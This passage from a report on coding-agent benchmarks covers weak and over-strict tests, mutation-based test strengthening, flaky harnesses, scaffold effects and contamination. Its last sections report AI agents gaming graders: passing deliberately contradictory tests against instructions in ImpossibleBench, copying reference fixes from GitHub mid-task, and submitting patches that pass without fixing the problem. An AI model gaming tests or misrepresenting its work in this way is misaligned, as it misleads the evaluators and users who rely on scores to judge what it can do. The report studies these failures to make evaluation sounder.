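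Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps show whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they have chosen the right one. This matters for coding agents, which can misread an issue and write competent code that does the wrong thing.

The mutation score itself is more controversial. Larger test sets kill more mutants and find more bugs simply because they are larger, and Just and colleagues did not control for size. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, controlled for size in nine C and Java programs and found only weak correlations between mutation score and the detection of real bugs. They also found that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real bugs, so the rest mostly add noise to the score. Even so, the highest-scoring test sets found significantly more bugs than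 random sets of the same size.

A mutation score is therefore a poor way to compare the tests of two benchmarks, but individual surviving mutants are a useful guide to what the tests are missing. Google's system, for example, shows developers at most seven surviving mutants per file during code review, without calculating a score, and leaves them to decide whether each deserves a new test.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens a benchmark

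SWE-ABS puts a language model in the developer's place. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 for most of the work, at a cost of about $2.50 per task. The first stage looks for code that the tests never run:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes new tests that include unusual cases.
2. It reviews these tests for checks that are too closely tied to the gold patch, such as an exact error message or an order that the issue doesn't require, and loosens them.
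3. A program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class. A coverage tool then identifies any of these lines that the tests never run, and GPT-5 writes tests to run them.

The second stage uses mutants to look for behaviour that the tests run but do not check properly:

4. GPT-5 writes up to two plausible but wrong patches for each task. They must relate to the issue, behave differently from the gold patch and pass the existing tests.
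5. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the gold patch.
6. If a wrong mutant passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it but accepts the gold patch. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

One mutant came from Astropy, an astronomy library that can read a type of data file in which NO marks a missing value. The issue was a request to make the file reader ignore case. The gold patch accepts any mixture of upper and lower case. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because no test tried a mixture. A fixed rule such as swapping < for > would be unlikely to produce this mistake, but a hurried programmer could easily make it.

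The vote is necessary because the mutants GPT-5 writes do not always contain the errors it describes. For a Matplotlib task, it described a deliberate error in the handling of grid lines, but its code differed from the gold patch only by a missing comment. When Yu and colleagues labelled 100 mutants by hand, the language models' verdict on equivalence matched the hand labels 98% of the time.

Most of the method's effect comes from asking a capable model to write more tests, and mutants account for a minority of it. The tests from the early steps alone rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 tasks and lowered agents' scores by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised these figures to 198 tasks and 11.3 points, and adding the mutant stage raised them to 251 tasks and 14.6 points.

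### A password that is not a string

Yu and colleagues use the task django-10973 to illustrate a gap in the original tests. Django can open a command-line session with a PostgreSQL database. The issue asked for a new way to supply the password, through an environment variable named PGPASSWORD. Environment variables are settings that a program passes to other programs, and Python requires them to be strings of text. The gold patch therefore converts the password first:

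    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

The original test uses the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 agent patches pass even though they never convert the password to a string. All 25 fail the new test, which uses a number as the password.

It is debatable whether the 25 patches should fail. The issue asks for a new way of passing the password and does not mention passwords stored as numbers. The patches are wrong if Django should accept a number as the password. Otherwise, they are just stricter than the gold patch.

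Other rejections are easier to defend. Sphinx, a documentation tool, converts Python's internal representation of code back into text. One agent's patch correctly prints A[1, 2] without extra parentheses, but it also turns A[()] into A[], which is not valid Python.

### Results on Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

On Verified, the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents (19.78%). The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), and Yu and colleagues count those 251 tasks as strengthened. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

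All 30 agents changed rank, and one fell from seventh to eighteenth. But their original scores were within 8.4 points of each other, so modest differences in the number of rejected patches were enough to reorder them. Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 entries from a separate leaderboard where every model works only through a command line. Those entries had original scores ranging from 8% to 74.4%, and no entry moved more than three places.

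This second comparison suggests that α, the share of incorrect patches that pass, rises steeply with ability. If the new tests are always right and the old ones never rejected correct work, α was 39% for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 2.5% for the much weaker Llama 4 Scout. This is probably because a strong model's incorrect patches tend to be nearly right, while a weak model's often fail outright. Weak tests would then inflate strong models' scores the most. Opus lost 16.4 points under the new tests and Scout lost 2.4, whereas a single value of α would predict a larger loss for Scout. However, overly strict new tests could produce a similar pattern, because a stronger model has more correct patches for them to reject.

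The team also sampled 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that at least one agent had passed. The new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 97 of these tasks (64.7%), and scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.5 points. The share of affected tasks varied by language, from 49 of 65 in Python to 2 of 11 in TypeScript.

Yu and colleagues call the strengthening rates on the two benchmarks comparable, but the rates were calculated on different bases. The Verified rate counts all 500 tasks, including any that no agent had passed, which had no accepted patches to reject. The Pro sample excludes such tasks, but it drew on only 13 agents, so the new tests had fewer patches to reject. The comparison still supports the team's main point that a benchmark can have weak tests even if it is hard for agents.

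### When the stronger tests are too strict

New tests can be too strict, like some of the originals. The task pytest-7205 is to fix a crash in pytest, a tool for running Python tests, that occurs when it tries to display certain binary data. The gold patch displays the data safely and shortens it to 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a limit, and the function the gold patch uses has a default limit of 240. But SWE-ABS produced a test that rejects any output longer than 42 characters.

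GPT-5's attempts to loosen such tests can also leave them too strict. In another Astropy task, a generated test required an exact error message about a missing column. The revised version accepts any message that contains "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of two columns. A clear message that is worded differently, such as one saying that the time column is missing, would still fail.

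Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 Verified tasks and found over-strict tests in 53 (10.6%). They corrected these before calculating the main results. They call the 10.6% a false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks with over-strict tests. The share of correct patches that the tests reject, β, could be higher or lower.

They also recalculated the results without the 53 tasks:

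| | All tasks, with corrected tests | Without the 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one newly rejected patch | 251 | 206 |
| Newly rejected patches | 2,184 | 1,683 |
| Share of the 11,041 accepted patches | 19.8% | 15.2% |
| Average fall in score | 14.6 points | 11.2 points |

The 15.2% is slightly too low because its denominator of 11,041 still includes patches for the 53 tasks. If every task had about the same number of accepted patches, the rate on the other 447 would be about 17%. On the same assumption, the corrected tests rejected about 43% of accepted patches on the 53 tasks, two and a half times the rate on the other tasks. Some over-strict checks may therefore remain in the corrected tests, although agents may also make more mistakes on those tasks.

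Accounting for the known over-strict tests lowers the 20% figure only to 15 to 17%. A larger uncertainty is whether the inspection found all of them. The team examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller categories. It had no category for valid patches, so the exercise does not estimate how many rejections were mistaken. The 20% is best read as the share of accepted patches that fail a stricter set of tests, rather than the share that are wrong.

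### Probe to Generate

Li and colleagues set stricter conditions for keeping a new test. Their system, PROBE, makes mutants of the gold patch by applying 32 fixed rules, such as changing "equal" to "not equal" or making a loop run only once. PROBE also uses GPT-5 mini to write ten variants per task that resemble a developer's plausible mistakes.

After removing variants that appeared equivalent to the gold patch, Li and colleagues found at least one surviving variant in 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%). Variants written by GPT-5 mini survived in 380 tasks, while those made by fixed rules survived in only 50. The 77% figure depends partly on how thoroughly the system searches for variants, and it does not measure the share of tasks on which agents' wrong patches pass.

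To find out why the variants had survived, the team examined 77 tasks by hand. In 43, the tests covered too few inputs. In 15, they didn't run part of the changed code, and in 13, they ran the code but checked the result too loosely. In the other six, the tests didn't account for the program's environment. One of these six was django-10973, where PROBE found a different gap than SWE-ABS had. Its variant fails if PGPASSWORD already has a value when the program starts, which never happens in the original test.

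The task django-11276 shows how a survivor leads to a new test. Django's escape() function replaces special characters with codes so that a browser displays them as text. The task was to change the format of these codes. A second function, urlize(), turns web addresses in text into links and has to convert the codes back first. The gold patch updates both functions, but the agent Trae updated only escape(). Its patch passed because the original test checks only escape().

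PROBE made a variant of the gold patch with altered code in urlize(), and the variant also passed the tests. This showed that the tests did not check urlize() after the change. GPT-5 mini then wrote a test that runs the two functions together and checks the final address. The gold patch passes this test, but the variant and Trae's patch fail it.

PROBE keeps a test only if the gold patch passes it and at least one surviving variant fails it. The test must also accept rewritten versions of the gold patch that behave identically, for example with different variable names or a different kind of loop. PROBE also uses a language model to find tests that depend on how the developer wrote the fix. The checks for over-strictness removed 23% of 1,316 candidate tests, leaving 1,014 that cover 211 tasks.

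The rewriting check catches tests that depend on the form of the code, but not tests that require an incidental behaviour of the gold patch. Only the language model's review could catch a 42-character limit like the one in the pytest task, because every rewritten version would have the same limit.

With the new tests, the scores of ten leading agents fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The tests rejected 329 patches, about 8.5% of those that had previously passed. The average drop ranged from 6.2 to 7.1 points across three complete runs of the process, so chance variation in the model's output had little effect.

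Two of the researchers examined 66 of the rejected patches. They report that all were invalid, but mention one ambiguous case in their discussion of limitations. Even if only one of the 66 was wrongly rejected, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as about 8%. Still, this is more direct evidence about false rejections than SWE-ABS offers.

### Two sets of tests, two different scores

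Seven agents appear in both studies with the same original score, which allows a direct comparison.

| Agent | Original score | With SWE-ABS tests | With PROBE tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 68.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.0% |
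| TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2% | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 60.4% | 67.8% |

The seven agents' scores fall by about 15 points on average with the SWE-ABS tests and 7 with PROBE's. The two methods agree much more closely on the ranking. Six of the agents finish in the same order under both, while TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code comes first under PROBE and third under SWE-ABS. Strengthened tests are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether an agent's score has passed a fixed cut-off.

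Part of the gap comes from how the methods select tests. SWE-ABS keeps many tests that GPT-5 wrote without targeting a specific mutant, and those tests produced most of its effect. PROBE keeps only tests that kill a surviving mutant and pass its checks for over-strictness. SWE-ABS is therefore likely to reject more valid patches than PROBE, while PROBE is likely to miss more wrong ones. The PatchDiff study estimated that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which is between PROBE's 8.5% and SWE-ABS's 20%, but its estimate comes from older agents.

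Both methods probably leave many errors undetected. UTBoost rejected 129 of the same patches when Li and colleagues ran it, but only 14 of these were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. Language models are also still limited as test writers. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), coding agents wrote tests for 165 open-source applications from descriptions of what each should do. The strongest agent's tests killed just over half of the mutants, each of which broke a single requirement. Letting agents run a correct version of the application did not improve the scores. SWE-ABS and PROBE give their models an easier job by supplying both the gold patch and a particular mutant to reject, but a test aimed at one mutant may miss a different mistake.

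Both methods discard or rewrite any new test that the gold patch fails, so they also cannot catch an agent that repeats the original developer's mistake.

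## Flaky tests and unstable harnesses

Even a well-designed test can give the wrong result if the outcome depends on something other than the patch. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. The harness that runs the agent and the tests can also fail, for example by running out of memory. Most of these faults cause correct work to fail, but a flaky test can also pass incorrect work, and careless rules for repeating failed runs make this more likely.

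### Why the same code passes and fails

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri et al., 2014) examined 201 changes that probably fixed flaky tests in 51 open-source projects, and identified the cause in 161. In 45% of these, the test started an operation and did not wait properly for it to finish. One test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and checked that the server was online. On a busy machine the server could take longer to start, and when it did, the test failed even though the database worked. The developers replaced the fixed pause with a wait for the server to respond.

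Another 20% of cases involved parts of a program running at the same time and interfering with each other. In 12%, the result depended on the order of the tests, because one test left behind a file or setting that affected another. Less common causes included network connections, dates, random numbers and collections with no fixed order.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, the 300-task subset, had flaky tests, some of which occasionally failed even the gold patch. Two Lite tasks have inconsistent results because they involve Python sets, which don't keep their items in any particular order. The gold patches sort the items, but some AI-written patches don't, so they pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order.

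An unstable result can also point to a real bug. Luo and colleagues found that 24% of the fixes for flaky tests changed the program itself, nearly always to correct a bug.

Dates and outside software can also cause tests to fail consistently. A test that uses a security certificate will pass until the certificate expires and fail every time afterwards. A new version of a library can break a test just as permanently.

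### How small failure rates add up

A patch has to pass every required test, so tiny failure rates accumulate. If each of n tests independently has a probability f of failing for no good reason, the chance that a correct patch fails is:

    1 − (1 − f)^n

If a task has 1,000 tests that each fail spuriously once in 10,000 runs, the chance of rejecting a correct patch is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. These rejections add to β in the general score formula. A task with 52 tests, which is typical of SWE-bench, would reject only 0.5% of correct patches at the same failure rate, but 5% if each test failed spuriously once in 1,000 runs.

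When tests fail together, the formula overstates how often the harness rejects correct patches. If a database crash makes all 1,000 tests fail in one of every 10,000 runs, each test fails as often as before, but the harness rejects only 0.01% of correct patches.

Evaluators can measure the combined effect by running the gold patch repeatedly, but a few runs are not enough. If the tests randomly reject a correct patch 9.5% of the time, there is a 74% chance that three runs of the gold patch will all pass and evaluators will miss the problem. With thirty runs, that chance falls to 5%.

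### Why rerunning only the failures raises scores

Software developers commonly rerun a failed test and accept the code if any run passes. Google, for example, reran failing tests ten times, according to Luo and colleagues. Rerunning saves developers from investigating false alarms, but in a benchmark it gives incorrect patches more chances to pass.

The table shows the effect on 60 correct and 40 incorrect patches, assuming that each run independently gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time.

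| Rule | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 54.0 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Rerun failures once, accept any pass | 59.4 | 7.6 | 67% |
| Rerun failures up to ten times, accept any pass | 60.0 | 27.4 | 87% |
| Run every patch three times, take the majority | 58.3 | 1.1 | 59% |

Few incorrect patches are likely to pass at random, but some do. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes rerunning a Python patch that SWE-Bench Pro had officially rejected. The patch passed once and failed on all the other runs, so a rule that accepts any pass would have counted it as a success.

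A neutral rule treats passes and failures alike. The evaluators choose the number of runs before they see any results, run every patch that many times and use the majority verdict or the average. They can still repeat a run that a machine fault interrupted, as long as they identify the fault from the logs and would also have repeated the run if it had passed. As another safeguard, Ding and colleagues suggest running the gold patch many times in advance and excluding tasks with unstable results. This changes which tasks the benchmark contains but does not favour passing patches over failing ones.

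Some published retry rules are less neutral. When Dan and colleagues compared agent software on SWE-Bench Pro V2, they reran attempts that had timed out or hit an infrastructure fault, but only if the attempt had not passed. Applying the rule to every system makes the comparison fairer, but the rule can only raise scores, and it gives more retries to systems that often time out.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) instead leave attempts lost to infrastructure faults out of the score. This is fair if the faults occur at random. If they mostly affect tasks that need a lot of memory, the remaining tasks may be easier than the full set.

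### Environments that will not build or stay the same

To run a project's tests, the harness needs the right version of Python and of every library the project uses. The original SWE-bench harness installed these with a tool called conda. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) acknowledges that this left too much unspecified, so results varied between computers. OpenAI also found that faulty setups could make tests fail regardless of the agent's code, and gave this as one of its reasons for revising the benchmark.

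In June 2024, the SWE-bench team moved to Docker, which packages a program with the software it needs in an isolated container. The gold patch then passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks.

Containers make results repeatable only if evaluators keep using the same ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, notes that the instructions for building SWE-bench's containers often don't specify exact library versions. One Django task, for example, accepts version 3.3.2 or later of the asgiref library. Anyone who rebuilds the container may therefore get different library versions, or find that a library is no longer available. Epoch could not build four of the 2,294 containers, and published ready-made copies of the others.

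Epoch also leaves 16 of the 500 Verified tasks out of its own evaluations because they don't run reliably on its infrastructure. Some need network access and others need incompatible library versions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calculates that leaving out these tasks would lower GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible difference is 3.2 points, for a model that solves the other 484 tasks and none of the 16, but that is unlikely because other systems have solved at least 11 of the 16.

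AI developers have made similar exclusions. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, but later repaired its set-up and used all 500.

A harness that accepts the gold patch may still reject other correct patches, so checking the gold patch alone can miss a serious fault. Ding and colleagues tested this on 11 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the Go programming language. They cut off internet access and supplied a local store of the libraries that the gold patch used. The gold patch passed on all 11 tasks, but six of 15 previously accepted AI patches failed. All six passed again once the store also contained the library versions they needed. They deliberately chose tasks where such failures were likely, so six in 15 is not a typical rate.

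### Memory, time and outages

Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. In 2026, Anthropic ran one Claude model on the benchmark under six resource settings, keeping everything else the same. Under the strictest setting, any task that exceeded its recommended allocation, even for a moment, was stopped. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports infrastructure errors on 5.8% of tasks at that setting and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without the cap.

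Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, so the extra resources must also have helped the agent solve problems.

One of the tasks requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large data-science libraries, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others do the calculation with Python's built-in tools and succeed under both tight and generous limits. A tight limit therefore rewards efficient methods, while a generous one measures more of what the agent can do with ample memory.

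The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each and found that the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. It advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups match.

Resource limits can also interfere with grading after the agent has finished. On 253 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the harness ran the tests for a whole Go project instead of the relevant part, which sometimes exhausted the memory or the time limit. On some Python tasks, it started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and then crashed without running any tests. Dan and colleagues list grading or environment defects as the main problem in 247 of the 731 public tasks, more than any other kind of defect. Most of the repairs changed which tests ran or how the harness read the results, so the 247 tasks had not necessarily all been giving wrong grades.

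The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set resource limits. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. An earlier update, version 2.1, changed 28 tasks. Snorkel AI reports that the score of one model and harness, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, then rose by 12.1 points. The update corrected unclear descriptions and resource limits as well as environments, so the environment repairs probably account for only part of the gain.

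Outside evaluators also depend on the service that runs the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes companies that returned incomplete answers or refused requests because of usage limits, and reports more of these problems with newer models. If the harness scores such errors as failures, the model appears weaker than it is. Epoch normally resolves these errors before publishing a score.

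### Random noise and systematic failure

Random noise changes from run to run and shrinks when evaluators average several runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by three models at Verified tasks. Scores from single runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of ten independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

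Averaging over runs does not correct for a systematic failure, such as a missing library that makes the same tasks impossible in every run.

To measure both kinds of grading error, Ding and colleagues reran the tests on 1,929 patches from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own agent software, and compared the results with the recorded verdicts. Only two patches passed on some runs and failed on others. This suggests that the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found comes mostly from agents writing different patches each time, and little from flaky tests. However, the three runs per patch in Ding and colleagues' study would miss most rare failures.

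Another 23 patches got the same verdict on every rerun, but that verdict differed from the recorded one. Nine were from two tasks whose tests need a website that the new set-up blocked, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The last seven were from a single Django task, and their disagreements had no clear cause. When the team repeated the work on a second machine, those seven verdicts matched the recorded ones. Rebuilding the containers changed the verdicts on 16 patches.

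Repeating the tests on the first machine would only have made these 23 verdicts look more reliable. To find systematic failures, evaluators have to change part of the setup, such as the machine, the container or the network access. None of the changes affected which version of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored highest, but that version had a large lead of 13 tasks.

### The agent software around the model

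A language model needs other software, called a scaffold, to work as a coding agent. The scaffold gives the model instructions and tools and controls how much of the earlier work the model can see. A poor scaffold can make a capable model fail. Brand and Denain found that some models often could not use the tools their scaffold provided, which led to failed attempts.

In 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold that looked up relevant text for the model to 28.3% with the CodeR scaffold. For later models, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Two reviews, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), collected published scores for the same model in different scaffolds.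 The table compares some of these scores with newer results.

| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% | 28.3% | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Verified | 33% | 57.6% | Brand and Denain |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 64.9% | 72.7% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
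| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6% | 96.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Verified (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | Liu and Han |

The gaps are smaller for the strongest recent models, partly because scores near 100% leave little room for differences. Many of the older comparisons also combine results from different organisations, so other parts of the set-up may have differed.

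Liu and Han ran a more controlled comparison, with seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated some runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest Verified tasks, changing the scaffold altered the result on 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning an unchanged system. Changing the model altered the result on 26%. No scaffold was best for every model.

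Some combinations of model and scaffold worked unusually badly. On the easier Verified tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the opposite result on the 45 hardest tasks, which are almost the same ones that Anthropic used with its 50% cut-off. It solved 20 and 21 of them in two runs with mini-SWE-agent (about 46% on average) and 27 in both runs with OpenCode (60%). Changing only the scaffold would have moved this model across the cut-off. On the other 445 tasks, the two scaffolds' scores differed by less than 2 percentage points.

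## Passing flawed tests through memorisation or gaming

A model can pass an over-strict test if it has already learned the detail that the task description leaves out. This can happen through contamination, which is exposure in training to the benchmark's tasks or solutions. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and AI developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen the gold patch, the discussion that led to it or a later version of the project.

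A capable model might solve a sound task without having memorised the answer, but memorisation can be the only way to pass an over-strict test. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks and 20 whose tests require a name that the task doesn't state. One model solves 72 of the sound tasks but has memorised none of the names, so it scores 72%. A weaker model solves 64 of the sound tasks but has memorised 12 of the names, so it scores 76% and ranks higher.

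The false-rejection and false-acceptance rates don't capture this problem, because a remembered fix is correct and accepting it is not an error. The fix counts towards p, the true success rate, but it is weak evidence that the model could fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

### Evidence from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

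In the task django-14725, for example, the model must add a way for web forms to edit existing records without creating new ones. The hidden tests use a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly require. In its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering), GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had perhaps added edit_only around version 4.1 or 4.2. It also wrote that the code it was working on might be older, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1.

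OpenAI interprets this as knowledge of Django's release notes. If so, removing every copy of SWE-bench from the model's training data would not have removed the advantage.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could vary the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task to the other model. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples it published.

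All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 received the identifier of django-11451 and part of its title, which mentions a missing username. It produced the exact condition in the gold patch, which also covers a missing password. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of django-11099, reproduced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and details of the description.

Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that an Astropy fix had changed and quoted the affected lines, including a comment word for word. This example is less convincing because the fix only deleted those lines, which were already in Astropy's public code. Opus may have remembered the library rather than the fix.

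The examples show that models have memorised particular tasks, but not how much this adds to their scores. OpenAI says that models which have seen a task are more likely to solve it, but it gives no figures and did not publish a count of contaminated tasks. A model may recall a patch under persistent questioning but not during ordinary work. It may also have memorised a useful name without revealing it when questioned. OpenAI also acknowledges that the three models probably differ in ability, which makes the results a poor basis for comparing developers.

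The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. But developers have since attached warnings to their own Pro scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a note about evidence of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's score and a footnote in which Anthropic says its memorisation screens flagged some problems for Claude Opus 4.7.

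### A score above the ceiling

Frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro seem higher than its number of broken tasks would allow. In OpenAI's July 2026 audit, AI agents and human engineers separately reviewed suspect tasks. The agents labelled 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and the engineers labelled 34.1%. If no patch could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers'. But OpenAI reports in its post on the audit that frontier models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks.

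Writing s for a model's score and b for the share of broken tasks, the smallest share of broken tasks that the model can have passed is:

    (s − (1 − b)) / b

For a score of 80.3%, this is 28% with the agents' labels and 42% with the engineers'.

Some of the broken tasks have low-coverage tests, which explain part of the excess. The next table assumes that the model passed all of these tasks and every sound one. The task counts are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

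| | Agents' labels | Engineers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed | 56 (28%) | 105 (42%) |
| Broken tasks with mainly low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Ceiling after adding the low-coverage tasks | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Fewest other broken tasks it can have passed | 26 of 170 (15%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |

These are minimums, because a real model will also fail some sound tasks. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed 109 of the agents' 200 broken tasks, or 55%.

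Passing this many broken tasks is not unusual. The leading submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as over-strict. It is harder to explain how the models pass them.

### Four possible explanations

A system may be able to guess the missing requirements. OpenAI defines an overly strict test as one that rejects many correct patches, so a patch can still pass if it happens to make the same choice as the original developer. Of the 27 repaired tasks that Dan and colleagues checked, at least one system had already passed nine before the repair.

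The auditors may also have counted too many tasks as broken. In a separate audit of the same benchmark, Dan and colleagues had engineers check 200 flagged tasks, and the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. More than half of the rejected flags were claims that the description gave away the solution. Over-counting alone could explain the 80.3% score only if at least 56 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents labelled as broken were sound.

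A third possibility is that the models memorised the fixes. The projects are public, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes are older than the models they tested.

Finally, an agent can look up the fix while it works. One frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them after Dan and colleagues blocked the site. The 114 lost passes are more than enough to account for the 56 to 105 unexplained ones, but many of the 114 may have been on sound tasks, and the run that produced the 80.3% score may not have had the same access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

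Further tests could separate these explanations. If the model that scored 80.3% were rerun without access to the internet or the project's later history, it could no longer pass by looking up the fix, but it could still pass through memory or guesswork. Scale AI's 276 tasks from private code could help separate those two, since a model is unlikely to have seen them. If someone audited those tasks to the same standard, passes on the broken ones would show how often a model can guess the missing detail. Engineers who had not seen the tests could also try to solve the tasks labelled as broken, to check whether too many had been given that label.

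Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the audit's findings without the label for each task, so outsiders can't yet match the model's passes to the broken tasks.

### Satisfying the tests without doing the task

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, divides cheating into two types. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines solution contamination as using information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming as exploiting a flaw in the scoring to pass without doing the intended task. A copied fix is usually correct code, but it is weak evidence of the model's ability. Grader gaming usually produces a false acceptance.

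*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured grader gaming with tasks that no honest solution could pass. The tests for 349 Verified tasks were altered to contradict the description. In the first version, a single expected result was wrong, and in the second, two checks contradicted each other. The instructions told agents to follow the description and to stop if they found a faulty test, so any pass meant that the agent had prioritised passing the tests over following the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in the first version and 54% in the second.

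The first version resembles an ordinary broken task whose test contradicts its description. On such tasks, a model that does what the user asked scores lower than one that does whatever passes the tests.

GPT-5's cheating rates do not apply directly to SWE-bench, which hides its tests. Zhong and colleagues let the agents read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times with feedback. When they hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. On the version with contradictory checks, looser wording in the instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%, while an option to flag a task for human attention lowered it to 9%.

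CAISI found little successful cheating when it searched its records of 2025 models. It examined five models, each of which had attempted 498 Verified tasks once. OpenAI's o3 used a newer version of the code to solve two tasks, and o4-mini passed five with patches that would clearly not fix the problem in real use. These cases make up about 0.1% and 0.2% of all attempts by the five models. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit known software vulnerabilities, the rate was 4.8%. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. These rates are lower bounds, because people confirmed each reported case but the search may have missed others.

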